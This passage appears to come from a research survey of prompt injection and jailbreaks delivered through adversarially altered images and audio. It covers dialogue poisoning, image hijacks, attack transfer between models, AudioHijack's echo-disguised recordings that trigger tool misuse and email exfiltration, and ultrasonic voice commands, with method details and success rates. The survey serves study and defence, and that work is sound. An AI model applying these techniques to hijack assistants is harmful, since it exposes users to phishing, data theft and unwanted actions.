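Optimising for a target output avoids the modality gap, because the image's vectors only have to make that output likely and don't have to resemble those of any text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this for what they call a targeted-output attack, which makes the model reply with text the attacker chose. In their examples, an altered image and an altered recording each made PandaGPT give the user a phishing message.

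They also wanted to influence the rest of the conversation, which they call dialogue poisoning. A chatbot has no memory of its own between turns, so the software sends it the whole conversation again with each new question. If the attacker can make the model's first reply contain an instruction $w$, the input for the second question $x_2^T$ becomes

$$x_1^T \,\|\, x^I + \delta \,\|\, w \,\|\, x_2^T$$

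The model now reads the instruction as ordinary text in its own earlier reply. The attacker doesn't have to do any further optimisation or predict the second question.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered making the model's first reply include a marker that opens the user's turn, so that the instruction would look like the user's next message. A chatbot might filter out such markers, so they instead made the model announce that it would always follow the instruction. LLaVA then talked like a pirate or like Harry Potter, and PandaGPT kept mentioning Italy after processing an altered recording. In another example, LLaVA still answered questions about the picture correctly while also mentioning a cow, as instructed.

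These attacks are proofs of concept. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had white-box access to small (7-billion-parameter) versions of both models and report no success rates. They didn't limit the size of the perturbation or try to hide it, although some of the results looked like ordinary image-processing faults. The user always began by asking for a description of the image or sound, which is a likely request but also the easiest to prepare for. Dialogue poisoning is also easy to notice because the instruction appears in the first reply, though this would matter less in an agent that acts without anyone reading its output.

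### Matching an instruction's vectors after all

In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) report some success with the approach that had failed for Bagdasaryan and colleagues. They started from random noise and adjusted it until some of the resulting vectors were close to the embeddings of a written instruction. This needs the encoder, the projection and the table of word embeddings, but it doesn't involve running the language model, so it takes less computation than optimising for an output.

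They were studying jailbreaks, so the instructions were harmful requests. In the simplest test, they gave each model the altered image or recording with no typed text. They generated up to five replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful. They also recorded how often a model recognised the request, counting refusals as recognition. The table gives results on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests.

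| Model | Recognised the request | Gave a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 91.7% | 74.2% |
| InternVL, 13 billion | 80.6% | 30.9% |
| InternVL, 34 billion | 86.2% | 42.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 83.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen-Audio (sound) | 84.6% | 61.4% |

The middle column is more useful for prompt injection because it shows how often an instruction got through the encoder. The larger LLaVA gave a harmful answer to only 2.7 per cent of the same requests when they were typed, so its safety training evidently didn't carry over to requests in image form.

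The modality gap is therefore less of a barrier than it first seemed, at least on these models. Several differences may explain the new result. Geng and colleagues accepted an approximate match and did not have to preserve a picture. LLaVA-1.5 also produces 576 vectors for an image, far more than the dozen tokens in an instruction, whereas PandaGPT produces one.

The method would need more work before it could serve as an indirect injection. An image made from noise looks like noise, so a user would have little reason to upload it. The tests also didn't include a user request that competed with the instruction. Geng and colleagues raised the success rate on the larger LLaVA to 81.3 per cent by adding helpful typed text, but a third party can't choose what the user types. They note that the method is hard to apply to commercial models because it needs access to the encoder.

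### Image hijacks

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had shown that the attack was possible, but not how reliable it was. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured its reliability in *Image Hijacks*, using a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA.

They tried four attacks:

- making the model output a fixed sentence that sends the user to a malicious website;
- making it write a command that emails the user's text to the attacker;
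- making it comply with harmful requests, which is a jailbreak;
- making it answer as if a false statement were true.

Bailey and colleagues drew on a collection of 52,000 ordinary instructions for the fixed sentence and the email command, holding back 1,000 for the test. For the jailbreak, they used a separate collection of harmful requests and held back 100. The images were therefore tested on requests that had not been used to make them. All four attacks worked more than 80 per cent of the time, and the fixed-sentence attack reached 100 per cent under some conditions. The fixed sentence had to match exactly, and the email command counted only if it was valid and contained the user's text. The email attack is the most worrying of the four, because an assistant connected to an email tool could carry out the command. However, they tested only the model, not a real assistant, which might have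 asked the user for approval.

To turn the false statement into an image, Bailey and colleagues first told LLaVA in text that the Eiffel Tower was now in Rome, asked it many unrelated questions, and recorded the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. They then optimised an image to produce the same probabilities without the typed instruction. The written answers alone would have been little help, since LLaVA names the same capital of the United States with or without the instruction. The probabilities differ slightly even when the answer doesn't, and the optimisation can use those differences. Bailey and colleagues chose this method because they too had tried to match the instruction's embedding, in informal tests, and failed.

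Bailey and colleagues couldn't produce a working image for the fixed sentence at the tightest limit they tried on changes to the image. Computing an image could take up to 12 hours on one data-centre processor, though an attacker only has to do this once. They also tested attacks that altered only a square patch of an image, which would suit someone who controls one picture on a web page. Later research on malicious image patches applies this idea to agents that read screenshots.

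Bailey and colleagues doubt that developers will fix this weakness soon. Researchers have spent years trying to make image classifiers resist perturbations. On one standard test with small photos, the best accuracy under attack rose only from 65.9 per cent in October 2020 to 70.7 per cent in August 2023.

### Changing the tone of an answer

A fixed reply looks odd if it doesn't answer the user's question. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to alter images so that models would answer the question, but with a slant. In one example, a user asks LLaVA about a chart of a falling share price. LLaVA generates a warning about investor confidence when the chart is unaltered, but text suggesting this could be a good time to buy when the chart has been altered to encourage a positive tone.

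The researchers took 15 photos and had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each one, along with answers in the desired style. They optimised each image on 40 per cent of its questions and tested it on the rest, allowing pixel values to change by up to 13 per cent of their full range. Each cell in the table gives the success rate for a typed instruction asking for the same style, then for the altered image.

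| Goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 61% / 44% | 68% / 41% | 36% / 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% / 33% | 25% / 5% | 2% / 18% |
| Answer in Spanish | 79% / 80% | 1% / 21% | 1% / 37% |
| Republican slant | 22% / 45% | 27% / 18% | 13% / 27% |
| Promote a named investment | 36% / 51% | 9% / 33% | 1% / 49% |
| Include the attacker's link | 11% / 22% | 9% / 25% | 1% / 31% |

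Without either kind of instruction, 11 to 18 per cent of the models' answers had a positive tone and 3 to 26 per cent had a negative one. The models never met the other four goals by chance. The negative-tone attack failed on InstructBLIP, where the rate of 18 per cent was lower than on clean images.

LLaVA did much worse with the images than with typed instructions on negative tone and political slant, so Zhang and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the two work about equally well for all twelve goals they tested. Where the image did better, the typed instruction had often done almost nothing. They suggest that the image restores abilities the language model lost when developers trained it to discuss pictures. Some of the results may have a simpler explanation, because they optimised the images directly on answers that contained the link or the advertisement.

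ChatGPT, used as a judge, rated about 96 per cent of the answers as relevant to the question and the picture. Users would find this attack much harder to notice than the one by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which the instruction appears in the model's output. Halving the limit on changes to the picture made them less visible but weakened the attack, and MiniGPT-4's rate of positive answers fell from 44 to 26 per cent.

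### Whether an image made for one model works on another

All the success rates so far come from white-box or grey-box attacks, but against a closed model the attacker has to rely on transfer. There was good reason to expect this to work, because perturbations had long transferred between image classifiers, and some strings of text that jailbroke open language models had also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

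In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised each image to make a model give useful answers to a range of harmful requests, then tried the image on other models. They tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

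The images always worked on the model they were made for and almost never on any other. Sharing an image encoder or a language model made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised single images against groups of eight models at once, a method that often helps attacks transfer. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but failed on models outside the group.

To find out where transfer begins, the researchers compared models that started from identical parts and differed in only one respect. When the second model had the same training data plus some extra, the attack partly transferred, raising the score from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the original model. Further training on the same data weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40 per cent, not far above the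 30 per cent without an attack.

Some developers skip the first of LLaVA's two training stages, which adjusts only the projection. An image made for a model trained without that stage had no effect on a two-stage model built from the same parts. This suggests that an attack depends on how a model's projection and language model were trained to work together, as well as on which projection and language model are used.

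Schaeffer and colleagues found strong transfer in one setting. An image optimised against eight models that were all very similar to the target worked almost as well as a direct attack, except on the two-stage model. They do not define "very similar" exactly. A company's lightly retrained version of a published model might well be similar enough, so keeping the retrained parameters secret may not protect it.

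The researchers failed to find transferable attacks, but they don't claim that none exist. They tested jailbreaks, which are demanding because the answer has to be both harmful and useful. An injection that only changes the tone of an answer might transfer more easily.

### Later claims of transfer

Zhang and colleagues made images for MiniGPT-4, tested them on four other open models, and report that the attack carried over. On average, positive answers rose from about 16 to 39 per cent and negative answers from about 12 to 33 per cent. Two of the four targets were other versions of MiniGPT-4, so the result partly agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings on similar models. Zhang and colleagues also saved ten versions of each image and reported the most successful one. An attacker who can't test images on the target would have to guess which version to use.

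Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, attacked two agents they had built, one for recipes and one for poems. The agents ran on Qwen2-VL or Phi-3.5-vision. To get around the modality gap, Wang and colleagues had an image generator draw a picture of the injected task, such as a person polishing a text. They then altered the user's photo so that four public image encoders would give it vectors similar to the drawing's. They changed no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 255. They call the method CrossInject.

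The attack combined the altered image with an instruction planted in a document or web page that the agent read, and with computed text added to the user's typed command. A third party normally can't alter what the user types, so the full attack needs more access than ordinary indirect injection. When the instruction was in a document and the injected task was to judge the sentiment of a text, the attack succeeded 67 to 78 per cent of the time without the altered image and 84 to 97 per cent with it. Random noise of the same strength gave no such gain. The altered image therefore helped, even without access to the agents' own models, but most of the success came from the text.

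Wang and colleagues tested an earlier image-only attack, and it failed in every trial. They take this as a sign that images alone can't hijack modern agents, but one method is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of transfer in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*. Their method, CrossMPI, changes only the image, again by at most 16 steps out of 255, to make the model answer a different question from the one the user asked. For everyday photos, for instance, the injected task was to name the animal in a picture of a sheep.

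Optimising for the output alone tends to produce an image that fits one model too closely. Yang and colleagues therefore also recorded the open model's internal vectors in a few middle layers as it processed the attacker's question and picture. They then altered the user's photo until the photo and the user's question together produced similar vectors in those layers. They also optimised over rotated, rescaled and blurred copies so that the image's effect would not depend on exact pixel positions.

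The experiments used 500 examples from each of three image collections. The table gives success rates on models that were not used to make the image.

| Target model | MSCOCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 96% | 93% | 81% |
| BLIVA | 91% | 94% | 88% |
| InstructBLIP | 91% | 94% | 82% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna | 90% | 70% | 52% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 28% | 27% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13% | 29% | 21% |

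The average is 66 per cent, but results differed sharply between model families. BLIVA, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all reuse image-processing parts from BLIP-2. Qwen2.5-VL, the newest model and the only one from outside this family, was the most resistant on all but one of the collections. In the exception, Yang and colleagues made the image on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL. On TextVQA, images from the BLIP-2 family worked on Qwen2.5-VL only about 10 per cent of the time. For each target, the table uses the result from the most successful source model, which an attacker couldn't identify in advance.

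Unlike the other injection studies, CrossMPI also assumes that the attacker knows the user's exact question and makes a separate image for it. Bailey and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested their images on questions they had not used in making them. CrossMPI's required output is also easier to produce, since naming a sheep is simpler than writing a valid email command. The model might name a sheep because it classifies the altered photo as one, without taking on a new task.

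Yang and colleagues attribute the improved transfer to using the middle layers, where the model combines the question with the picture. Their comparison gives little support to this explanation, because using early or final layers instead lowered success by less than three percentage points. The method as a whole still transfers better than optimising for the output alone, which averaged about 15 per cent success on the same targets. That low rate fits the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, who also optimised for outputs.

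The two sides therefore disagree less than their headline claims suggest. Both find that attacks transfer best between closely related models. The newer methods seem to extend transfer to less closely related models, at least for simple outputs. Settling the disagreement would require testing the newer methods on the models and harmful requests that Schaeffer and colleagues used, or testing CrossMPI on unrelated models with a more demanding task and a question not known in advance.

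Nearly all of these results come from open models. Zhang and colleagues also tested their images on a closed model, GPT-4o, and got their weakest result. Images meant to produce a positive tone lowered the share of positive answers from 28 to 23 per cent, and images meant to produce a negative tone raised the share of negative answers only from 5 to 6 per cent. Neutral answers rose from 67 to 83 per cent, but most of GPT-4o's answers were neutral anyway. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may process images in an unknown way before the model receives them, or use a different kind of encoder. Geng and colleagues also cite work from 2023 on Bard, Google's closed assistant at the time, in which altered images led to wrong descriptions, which is easier than getting a model to follow an instruction.

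An attacker who can't optimise an image against the target model or a closely related one will probably do better with readable text, as Zhu's comparison of faint text with transferred perturbations suggests.

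## Experiments with recordings altered by optimisation

A recording, like an image, is a list of numbers, so an attacker can alter it by the same method. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples per second, which gives the attacker 240,000 numbers to adjust in a 15-second clip. Researchers first tried this on speech recognisers, which only transcribe speech. Audio-language models are a more attractive target because some can send email or download files.

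### Attacks on speech recognisers

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. For each of 100 recordings of people speaking, they picked ten wrong transcripts at random and altered the recording to make DeepSpeech produce each one exactly. This worked every time. The change was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which they compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a sentence, or speech as nothing at all.

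Image classifiers sometimes fail after a single step along the gradient. DeepSpeech's output depends on the sound in a much less linear way, so Carlini and Wagner had to repeat the gradient calculation many times to get a chosen transcript. Each recording took about an hour to make on one consumer graphics card.

Random noise could stop the altered recordings from working, even when it was too faint to affect DeepSpeech's transcripts of ordinary speech. Carlini and Wagner made versions that survived noise or MP3 compression, but the changes had to be 10 to 15 decibels louder. The attack did not work when they played the recordings through a loudspeaker and picked them up with a microphone. Carlini and Wagner left open whether a recording made for one recogniser would work on another.

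In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues hid their changes to recordings under louder sounds, and confirmed with human listeners that the changes were hard to hear. The researchers tested room acoustics only in simulation. Another attack, CommanderSong, had already worked through the air, but *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) notes that CommanderSong had been tested only with music clips and added noticeable noise.

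Later attacks on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper come closer to prompt injection. Whisper can either transcribe speech or translate it into English, and the operator chooses the task with a special token in its text input. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second sound that stops Whisper from transcribing any speech after it. The researchers optimised the sound to have the same effect as the token that marks the end of a text.

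Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used a short sound to switch Whisper from transcription to translation. They set Whisper to transcribe French speech and put the sound at the start of each clip. Their weakest version, also 0.64 seconds long, made Whisper produce English for about 43 per cent of clips. A five-second version, with a loudness limit 100 times higher, did so for about 98 per cent. Whisper nearly always produced either a full English translation or an ordinary French transcript. The switch also worked on about 95 per cent of German and Russian clips, though the translations were worse than Whisper's usual ones.

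The sound changes what Whisper does with the speech, overriding a setting that the operator entered as text, but it doesn't specify any words. Whisper has only two tasks to switch between, so an attacker can do little damage this way.

### From recognisers to assistants

When attacking a recogniser, Carlini and Wagner controlled the whole recording and knew the rest of the system. An audio-language model also receives the user's request, which strongly affects the output and which the attacker can't see. Chen and colleagues developed AudioHijack, published in April 2026, to attack these models without seeing the request. As in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has the model's parameters but can alter only the recording.

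Chen and colleagues chose to optimise the recording for a target output, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had done. They rejected mixing a spoken instruction into the recording because a user could hear it and some models don't take instructions from speech. They also rejected matching the embeddings of a written instruction because of the modality gap, although Geng and colleagues had some success with that approach on Qwen-Audio, a model Chen and colleagues also used.

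The attacker usually optimises the recording to make the model output a short target sentence, such as a claim that the recording is empty or a promise to talk like a pirate. The model then predicts the rest of its reply from that sentence, so the reply tends to stay consistent with it. To misuse a tool, the attacker makes the model output either the tool call itself or a sentence agreeing to make it.

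The optimisation minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L_{total} = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{pen} + \beta L_{att}$$

$L_{adv}$ is the loss on the target output, averaged over many possible user requests. $L_{pen}$ grows as the recording sounds less natural, and $L_{att}$ grows when the model's attention to the recording is too low. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

### Getting a gradient through a codebook

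When an audio-language model converts sound into codebook entries, an attacker can't use the usual gradient calculation. Suppose the system represents a stretch of sound by a single number, 2.3, and the codebook has entries at 1, 2 and 3. The system picks 2, the nearest entry. If the attacker changes the sound slightly and the number becomes 2.4, the system still picks 2, so the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker can't tell whether to raise or lower the number.

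For the gradient calculation, Chen and colleagues replace the choice of one entry with a weighted mixture of all of them. They add some randomness to the weights, but without it the weight of entry $k$ is

$$z_k = \frac{\exp(-|e - c_k|/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-|e - c_j|/\tau)}$$

where $e$ is the number that describes the sound, $c_k$ is the codebook entry, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread. With $\tau = 1$, the entries 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33 when the number is 2.3. At 2.4 the weights are 0.17, 0.46 and 0.37. The mixture has moved towards 3 although the system would still pick 2, so the attacker can calculate whether moving further in that direction would help.

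Chen and colleagues use the mixture only to calculate the gradient. When they run the model forwards, they still choose a single codebook entry, as the real system does. Nine of the 13 audio-language models they tested don't need this step, because they use continuous features and no codebook.

### Competing with the user's request

To produce each new token, a language model gives every earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much that token contributes. The weights add up to one, so a recording can gain attention only if something else in the input loses it. Chen and colleagues noticed that when an altered recording failed on a new request, the model's attention had shifted from the recording to the request.

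They addressed this in two ways. They optimised each recording over 100 different requests. They also measured $W$, the average attention that the tokens of the target output gave to the recording across all the model's layers and attention heads, and added the term

$$L_{att} = \max(\kappa - W,\, 0)$$

This is zero as long as the attention stays above a floor $\kappa$, and rises as the attention falls below it.

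Chen and colleagues tested each part separately on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. Recordings optimised for a single request succeeded on 18 to 65 per cent of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour. Recordings optimised over many requests succeeded on more than 77 per cent. Adding the attention term raised success by 11 to 33 percentage points for the single-request recordings, but by only 1 to 14 points for those optimised over many requests.

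Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using many requests. The attacker doesn't need a large collection, since success stayed above 64 per cent with only 20 requests. Attention to the recording also rose during optimisation without the extra term, but this rise could be either a cause or a result of the attack working. The gains from adding the term are better evidence that attention matters. The shift in attention may also reveal the attack, and Chen and colleagues tried using it for detection.

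### Disguising the change as echo

Adding small numbers to each sample of a recording tends to produce a hiss that listeners notice. Chen and colleagues made the change resemble the echo of a room. In a room, a microphone picks up each sound directly and then again as fainter, delayed copies that have bounced off the walls. An engineer can add this echo to a recording with a calculation called convolution:

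$$y_n = \sum_k h_k\, x_{n-k}$$

Here $x$ is the original recording, $y$ is the result, and $h$ lists the strength of the copy at each delay. If $h_0 = 1$, $h_2 = 0.3$ and the rest are zero, each sample of $y$ is the corresponding sample of $x$ plus 30 per cent of the sample of $x$ two places earlier.

The attacker adjusts $h$ and leaves the original samples unchanged. Chen and colleagues started from the measured echo of a real room and let $h$ vary from one short stretch of the recording to the next. The term $L_{pen}$ keeps the result close to the same recording with the real room's echo. They then smoothed the joins between stretches and restored the original loudness. Because the change consists of copies of the recording, it falls mostly at the same times and frequencies as the recording, which makes it less noticeable than a hiss.

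Chen and colleagues measured how well the changes were hidden by comparing the power of the recording with the power of the change. For speech, the ratio was 29 decibels with the echo method, so the recording had about 800 times the power of the change. Two standard ways of adding a perturbation gave 22 and 10 decibels. The ratio was highest for music, at 30 decibels.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the echo method because Chen and colleagues measured its changes against a copy of the recording that already had a room's echo, so the echo itself didn't count as a change. A user who knows the original song might notice that it sounds different, even if someone who had never heard it would not. Chen and colleagues also relied on acoustic measures and didn't run tests with human listeners, although Qin and colleagues had done so for speech recognisers. The measures suggest that the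 altered clips sound natural, but they can't establish that people won't notice anything.

### Results on 13 open models

Chen and colleagues targeted 13 open models with between two and nine billion parameters. For each model, they prepared ten target sentences covering five misbehaviours: claiming it can't hear, refusing to help, stating a falsehood, giving the user a phishing link and taking on a persona. They tested a sixth, tool misuse, separately. Each altered recording lasted 15 seconds, and they tested it with 100 requests that they had not used to make it, some typed and some spoken by real people.

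The 13,000 trials used only about 130 altered recordings, one for each combination of model and target sentence. They are good evidence that a recording works across many requests, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed in making such a recording from an arbitrary clip.

The exact target sentence appeared in 89 to 95 per cent of trials on average, depending on the misbehaviour. Three other language models judged whether the whole reply showed the intended misbehaviour, and put the rate at 84 to 94 per cent. The two measures sometimes differed because a model can output the attacker's sentence and then correct it later in the same reply. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, for example, were more likely than the others to correct the injected falsehood.

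The length of the user's request barely affected the attack's success, although success varied more for spoken requests than for typed ones and fell slightly when a spoken request ran past 100 tokens. Making the models' choice of words more random weakened the attack, especially for tool misuse, where a small error can make the tool call invalid.

SpeechGPT was the exception: the target sentence appeared in only 23 to 57 per cent of its trials, and the judges found the misbehaviour in 15 to 42 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook, whose 1,000 entries give the attacker few sounds to choose from. The other two codebook models, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, have more than 16,300 entries each and were as vulnerable as the rest. The explanation is plausible, but three models that also differ in other ways are too few to confirm it. A smaller codebook would probably also make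 an assistant worse at understanding sound.

### Tool calls

Three of the models could use tools, and Chen and colleagues gave them four: web search, file download, a calendar and email. They scored each attack by multiplying three proportions:

$$\text{success} = P_i \times P_s \times P_e$$

$P_i$ is the share of trials in which the model called the tool at all. $P_s$ is the share of those calls with valid syntax, and $P_e$ is the share of the valid calls that ran with the right tool and details.

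The hardest task had two steps, in which the model had to list the user's calendar events and then email them to the attacker. For Voxtral-Mini the score was

$$0.63 \times 0.97 \times 0.96 \approx 0.59$$

Nearly all of the failures come from the first factor. Voxtral-Mini produced the attacker's sentence agreeing to the task in 89 per cent of trials, but it often stalled the attack by asking the user for confirmation before sending the email. Counting the sentence alone would therefore have overstated the danger by half.

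| Task and form of the target output | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Web search, sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| File download, tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| File download, sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Calendar, then email, sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Chen and colleagues report a range of 79 to 96 per cent for the whole study. The lowest figure is the average for the two-step task across the three models, and the highest is the average for a web search with a ready-made tool call.

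Ready-made tool calls mostly worked better than sentences. Chen and colleagues infer that developers have trained these models too heavily on producing structured output. A simpler explanation is that a recording optimised for a sentence still requires the model to turn that sentence into a correct call, a step that optimising for the call itself removes.

### Longer recordings

Most meetings and podcasts are much longer than a 15-second clip, so Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds within longer recordings of companies' earnings calls. They tested the recordings on Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, trying to make it claim that it couldn't hear.

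| Length of recording | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 3 minutes | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 76% |
| 7 minutes | 73% |
| 9 minutes | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 58% |

This decline is consistent with competition for attention, because a longer recording contains more unaltered sound for the model to attend to. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording instead of 15 raised the success rate back to 89 per cent, so an attacker who controls more of a recording can offset much of the decline. Computing the alterations took 32 minutes for the shortest recording and 107 minutes for the longest, on two data-centre processors.

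The experiment covers one small model and one easy misbehaviour. Having less sound to alter affected tool misuse more than other misbehaviours, so tool misuse might well decline faster. Chen and colleagues had too little computer memory to test recordings longer than ten minutes, and an hour-long meeting remains untested.

### Transfer to commercial services

Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral. The Azure agent and the smaller Mistral agent run versions of models that anyone can download, so the researchers could make the recordings on their own copies, but they did not know how the services format tool instructions. For the larger Mistral agent, Voxtral-Small, they used recordings made on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a language model about an eighth of the size.

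| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini | Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses to help | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These figures overstate how well an attacker starting from scratch would do, because Chen and colleagues used only attacks that had already succeeded on their own copies of the models, 50 for each misbehaviour. Even so, little more than half of the phishing attacks that had worked on the local copy of Voxtral-Mini worked through the service, which nominally ran the same model. Random variation in the model's replies may explain some of the drop, and differences in the surrounding software may explain the rest.

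Attacks transferred to Voxtral-Small, which has a much larger language model, between 14 and 65 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharing an image encoder did not help image jailbreaks transfer. The attacks may have transferred better here because the two Voxtral models, which come from one developer, resemble each other in training as well as in their encoder. Most of the target sentences were also easier to produce than a useful answer to a harmful request. The phishing link, which had to be exact, transferred worst.

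Attacks appear to transfer much less well to unrelated audio models. Chen and colleagues call this transfer insufficient, especially between model families. *Muting Whisper* reports a similar limit for speech recognisers. A single sound could silence several versions of Whisper if the researchers included them all in the optimisation, but the attack remained specific to Whisper. An attacker therefore needs the parameters of the target or of a closely related model.

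### The companies' response and the press coverage

Chen and colleagues reported the attack to Mistral and Microsoft and published their code and data. According to Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos Can Hijack Your AI Voice Chatbot*, Mistral did not answer a request for comment from IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft replied that the study tested direct interactions with the model, and that developers who build it into an application can add further protections. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation suggest that such protections could help if developers add them. Chen and colleagues concede that they tested only standalone models and simple agents, not complete products or devices.

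Futurism also describes an altered podcast or video playing in the background and taking over a nearby phone or smart speaker. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They gave the models digital files and didn't play them through a loudspeaker to a microphone in a room. Carlini and Wagner's recordings had failed when played that way. Chen and colleagues' results apply more directly to a user who uploads a clip, or to an agent that downloads one.

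## Experiments with spoken commands mixed into what a microphone hears

An attacker near a listening device can play a spoken command aloud, which is a cruder method than Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack. The microphone then picks up the user's voice and the command as one signal. A user would notice a plain command, so most of this research is about disguising it.

### Commands that sound like noise

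Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Cocaine Noodles*, made commands that phones recognised but people took for noise. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, developed the idea further by attacking Google's voice assistant as a black box. Speech recognisers of that time reduced each short stretch of sound to a few numbers describing its main frequencies. The researchers computed these numbers for a spoken command, then rebuilt a sound from them and added noise. This removed details that people rely on but the recogniser ignores. They kept more detail if the phone no longer recognised the command, and less if a person still understood it.

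The researchers played three commands to two phones from about three metres away, with background noise. The phones recognised 85 per cent of the ordinary commands and 60 per cent of the disguised ones. Online workers, who could replay each clip, understood 81 per cent of the ordinary commands and 41 per cent of the disguised ones. Results varied widely between commands. The disguised "OK Google" worked on the phones 95 per cent of the time, while only 22 per cent of workers' transcripts had the right meaning. Workers understood the disguised "call 911" 94 per cent of the time, more often than the ordinary version. The researchers had judged it unintelligible, which shows that attackers who already know the words can badly misjudge how well they are disguised.

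A white-box version worked better. Carlini and colleagues computed sounds from scratch for Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, and repeatedly played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them as part of the optimisation. This is probably why the sounds still worked when played through the air, unlike Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings of 2018. One command took 32 hours to make, and Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away. Listeners wrote 377 transcripts of the white-box commands, and only one had the right meaning. People could still hear a noise, but most didn't think it was speech.

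### Commands carried by ultrasound

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) made the command inaudible by shifting a recorded voice above 20 kHz, beyond human hearing. They relied on a flaw in the microphone to shift it back.

An ideal microphone produces an electrical signal proportional to the sound. A real one adds a small amount of the sound's square:

$$s_{out} = A\,s_{in} + B\,s_{in}^2$$

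The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone of frequency $f_c$ and varies its strength to follow the voice $m$, so that $s_{in} = (1 + m)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$. Squaring this gives

$$s_{in}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 2m + m^2)\,\big(1 + \cos(4\pi f_c t)\big)$$

The device then filters out everything above the range of hearing, including the first term $A\,s_{in}$ and the part multiplied by the last cosine. This leaves $B(\tfrac{1}{2} + m + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2)$. The middle term is the attacker's voice, now at its normal pitch, and the last is distortion. This happens in the hardware, before the device converts the signal to numbers, so the speech recogniser receives an ordinary-sounding command that nobody in the room heard.

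Zhang and colleagues tested injected commands on 16 kinds of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, and the commands worked on nearly all of them. They made an iPhone start a video call and changed the navigation in an Audi. An attack succeeded only if the device recognised every word. The attacker also had to wake the device, which was harder with Siri because it responds to its owner's voice. When the researchers trained Siri on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 others could also wake it.

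The attack's main weakness was its short range, which was at most 175 centimetres and under ten for some phones. The range depended mostly on the microphone and other audio hardware, and differed widely even between iPhone models running the same assistant. Noise also made the attack less reliable. An inaudible command to turn on airplane mode worked on an Apple Watch every time in simulated office noise, but only 30 per cent of the time in street noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put such a command in an online video. This seems doubtful, because most phones of the time could not play the necessary frequencies, and the researchers had to add an ultrasonic speaker to the phone they used as a portable transmitter.

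A better microphone would stop the attack, but the researchers at Zhejiang University pointed out that this doesn't help people who already own a vulnerable phone.

### Why agents change the stakes

These older assistants treated whatever they recognised as a command, so an attacker only had to get the words transcribed, without persuading a model to follow them over the user's request. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) noted that voice interfaces often obeyed any nearby device that could play audio. The possible damage depended on the few functions the assistants had, such as placing a call or opening a web page.

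An agent built on a language model can combine its tools in response to one sentence, for example by looking up the user's location and texting it to a stranger. If the agent listens throughout a conversation, the attacker doesn't need to imitate the wake phrase, because the user has already started the session. But a language model can also detect that a command makes no sense in context and ask about it, as Voxtral-Mini did before sending email in the AudioHijack tests. Older assistants had little ability to do this, so their record doesn't predict how often an agent would comply.

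### Adding sounds and speech to a recording

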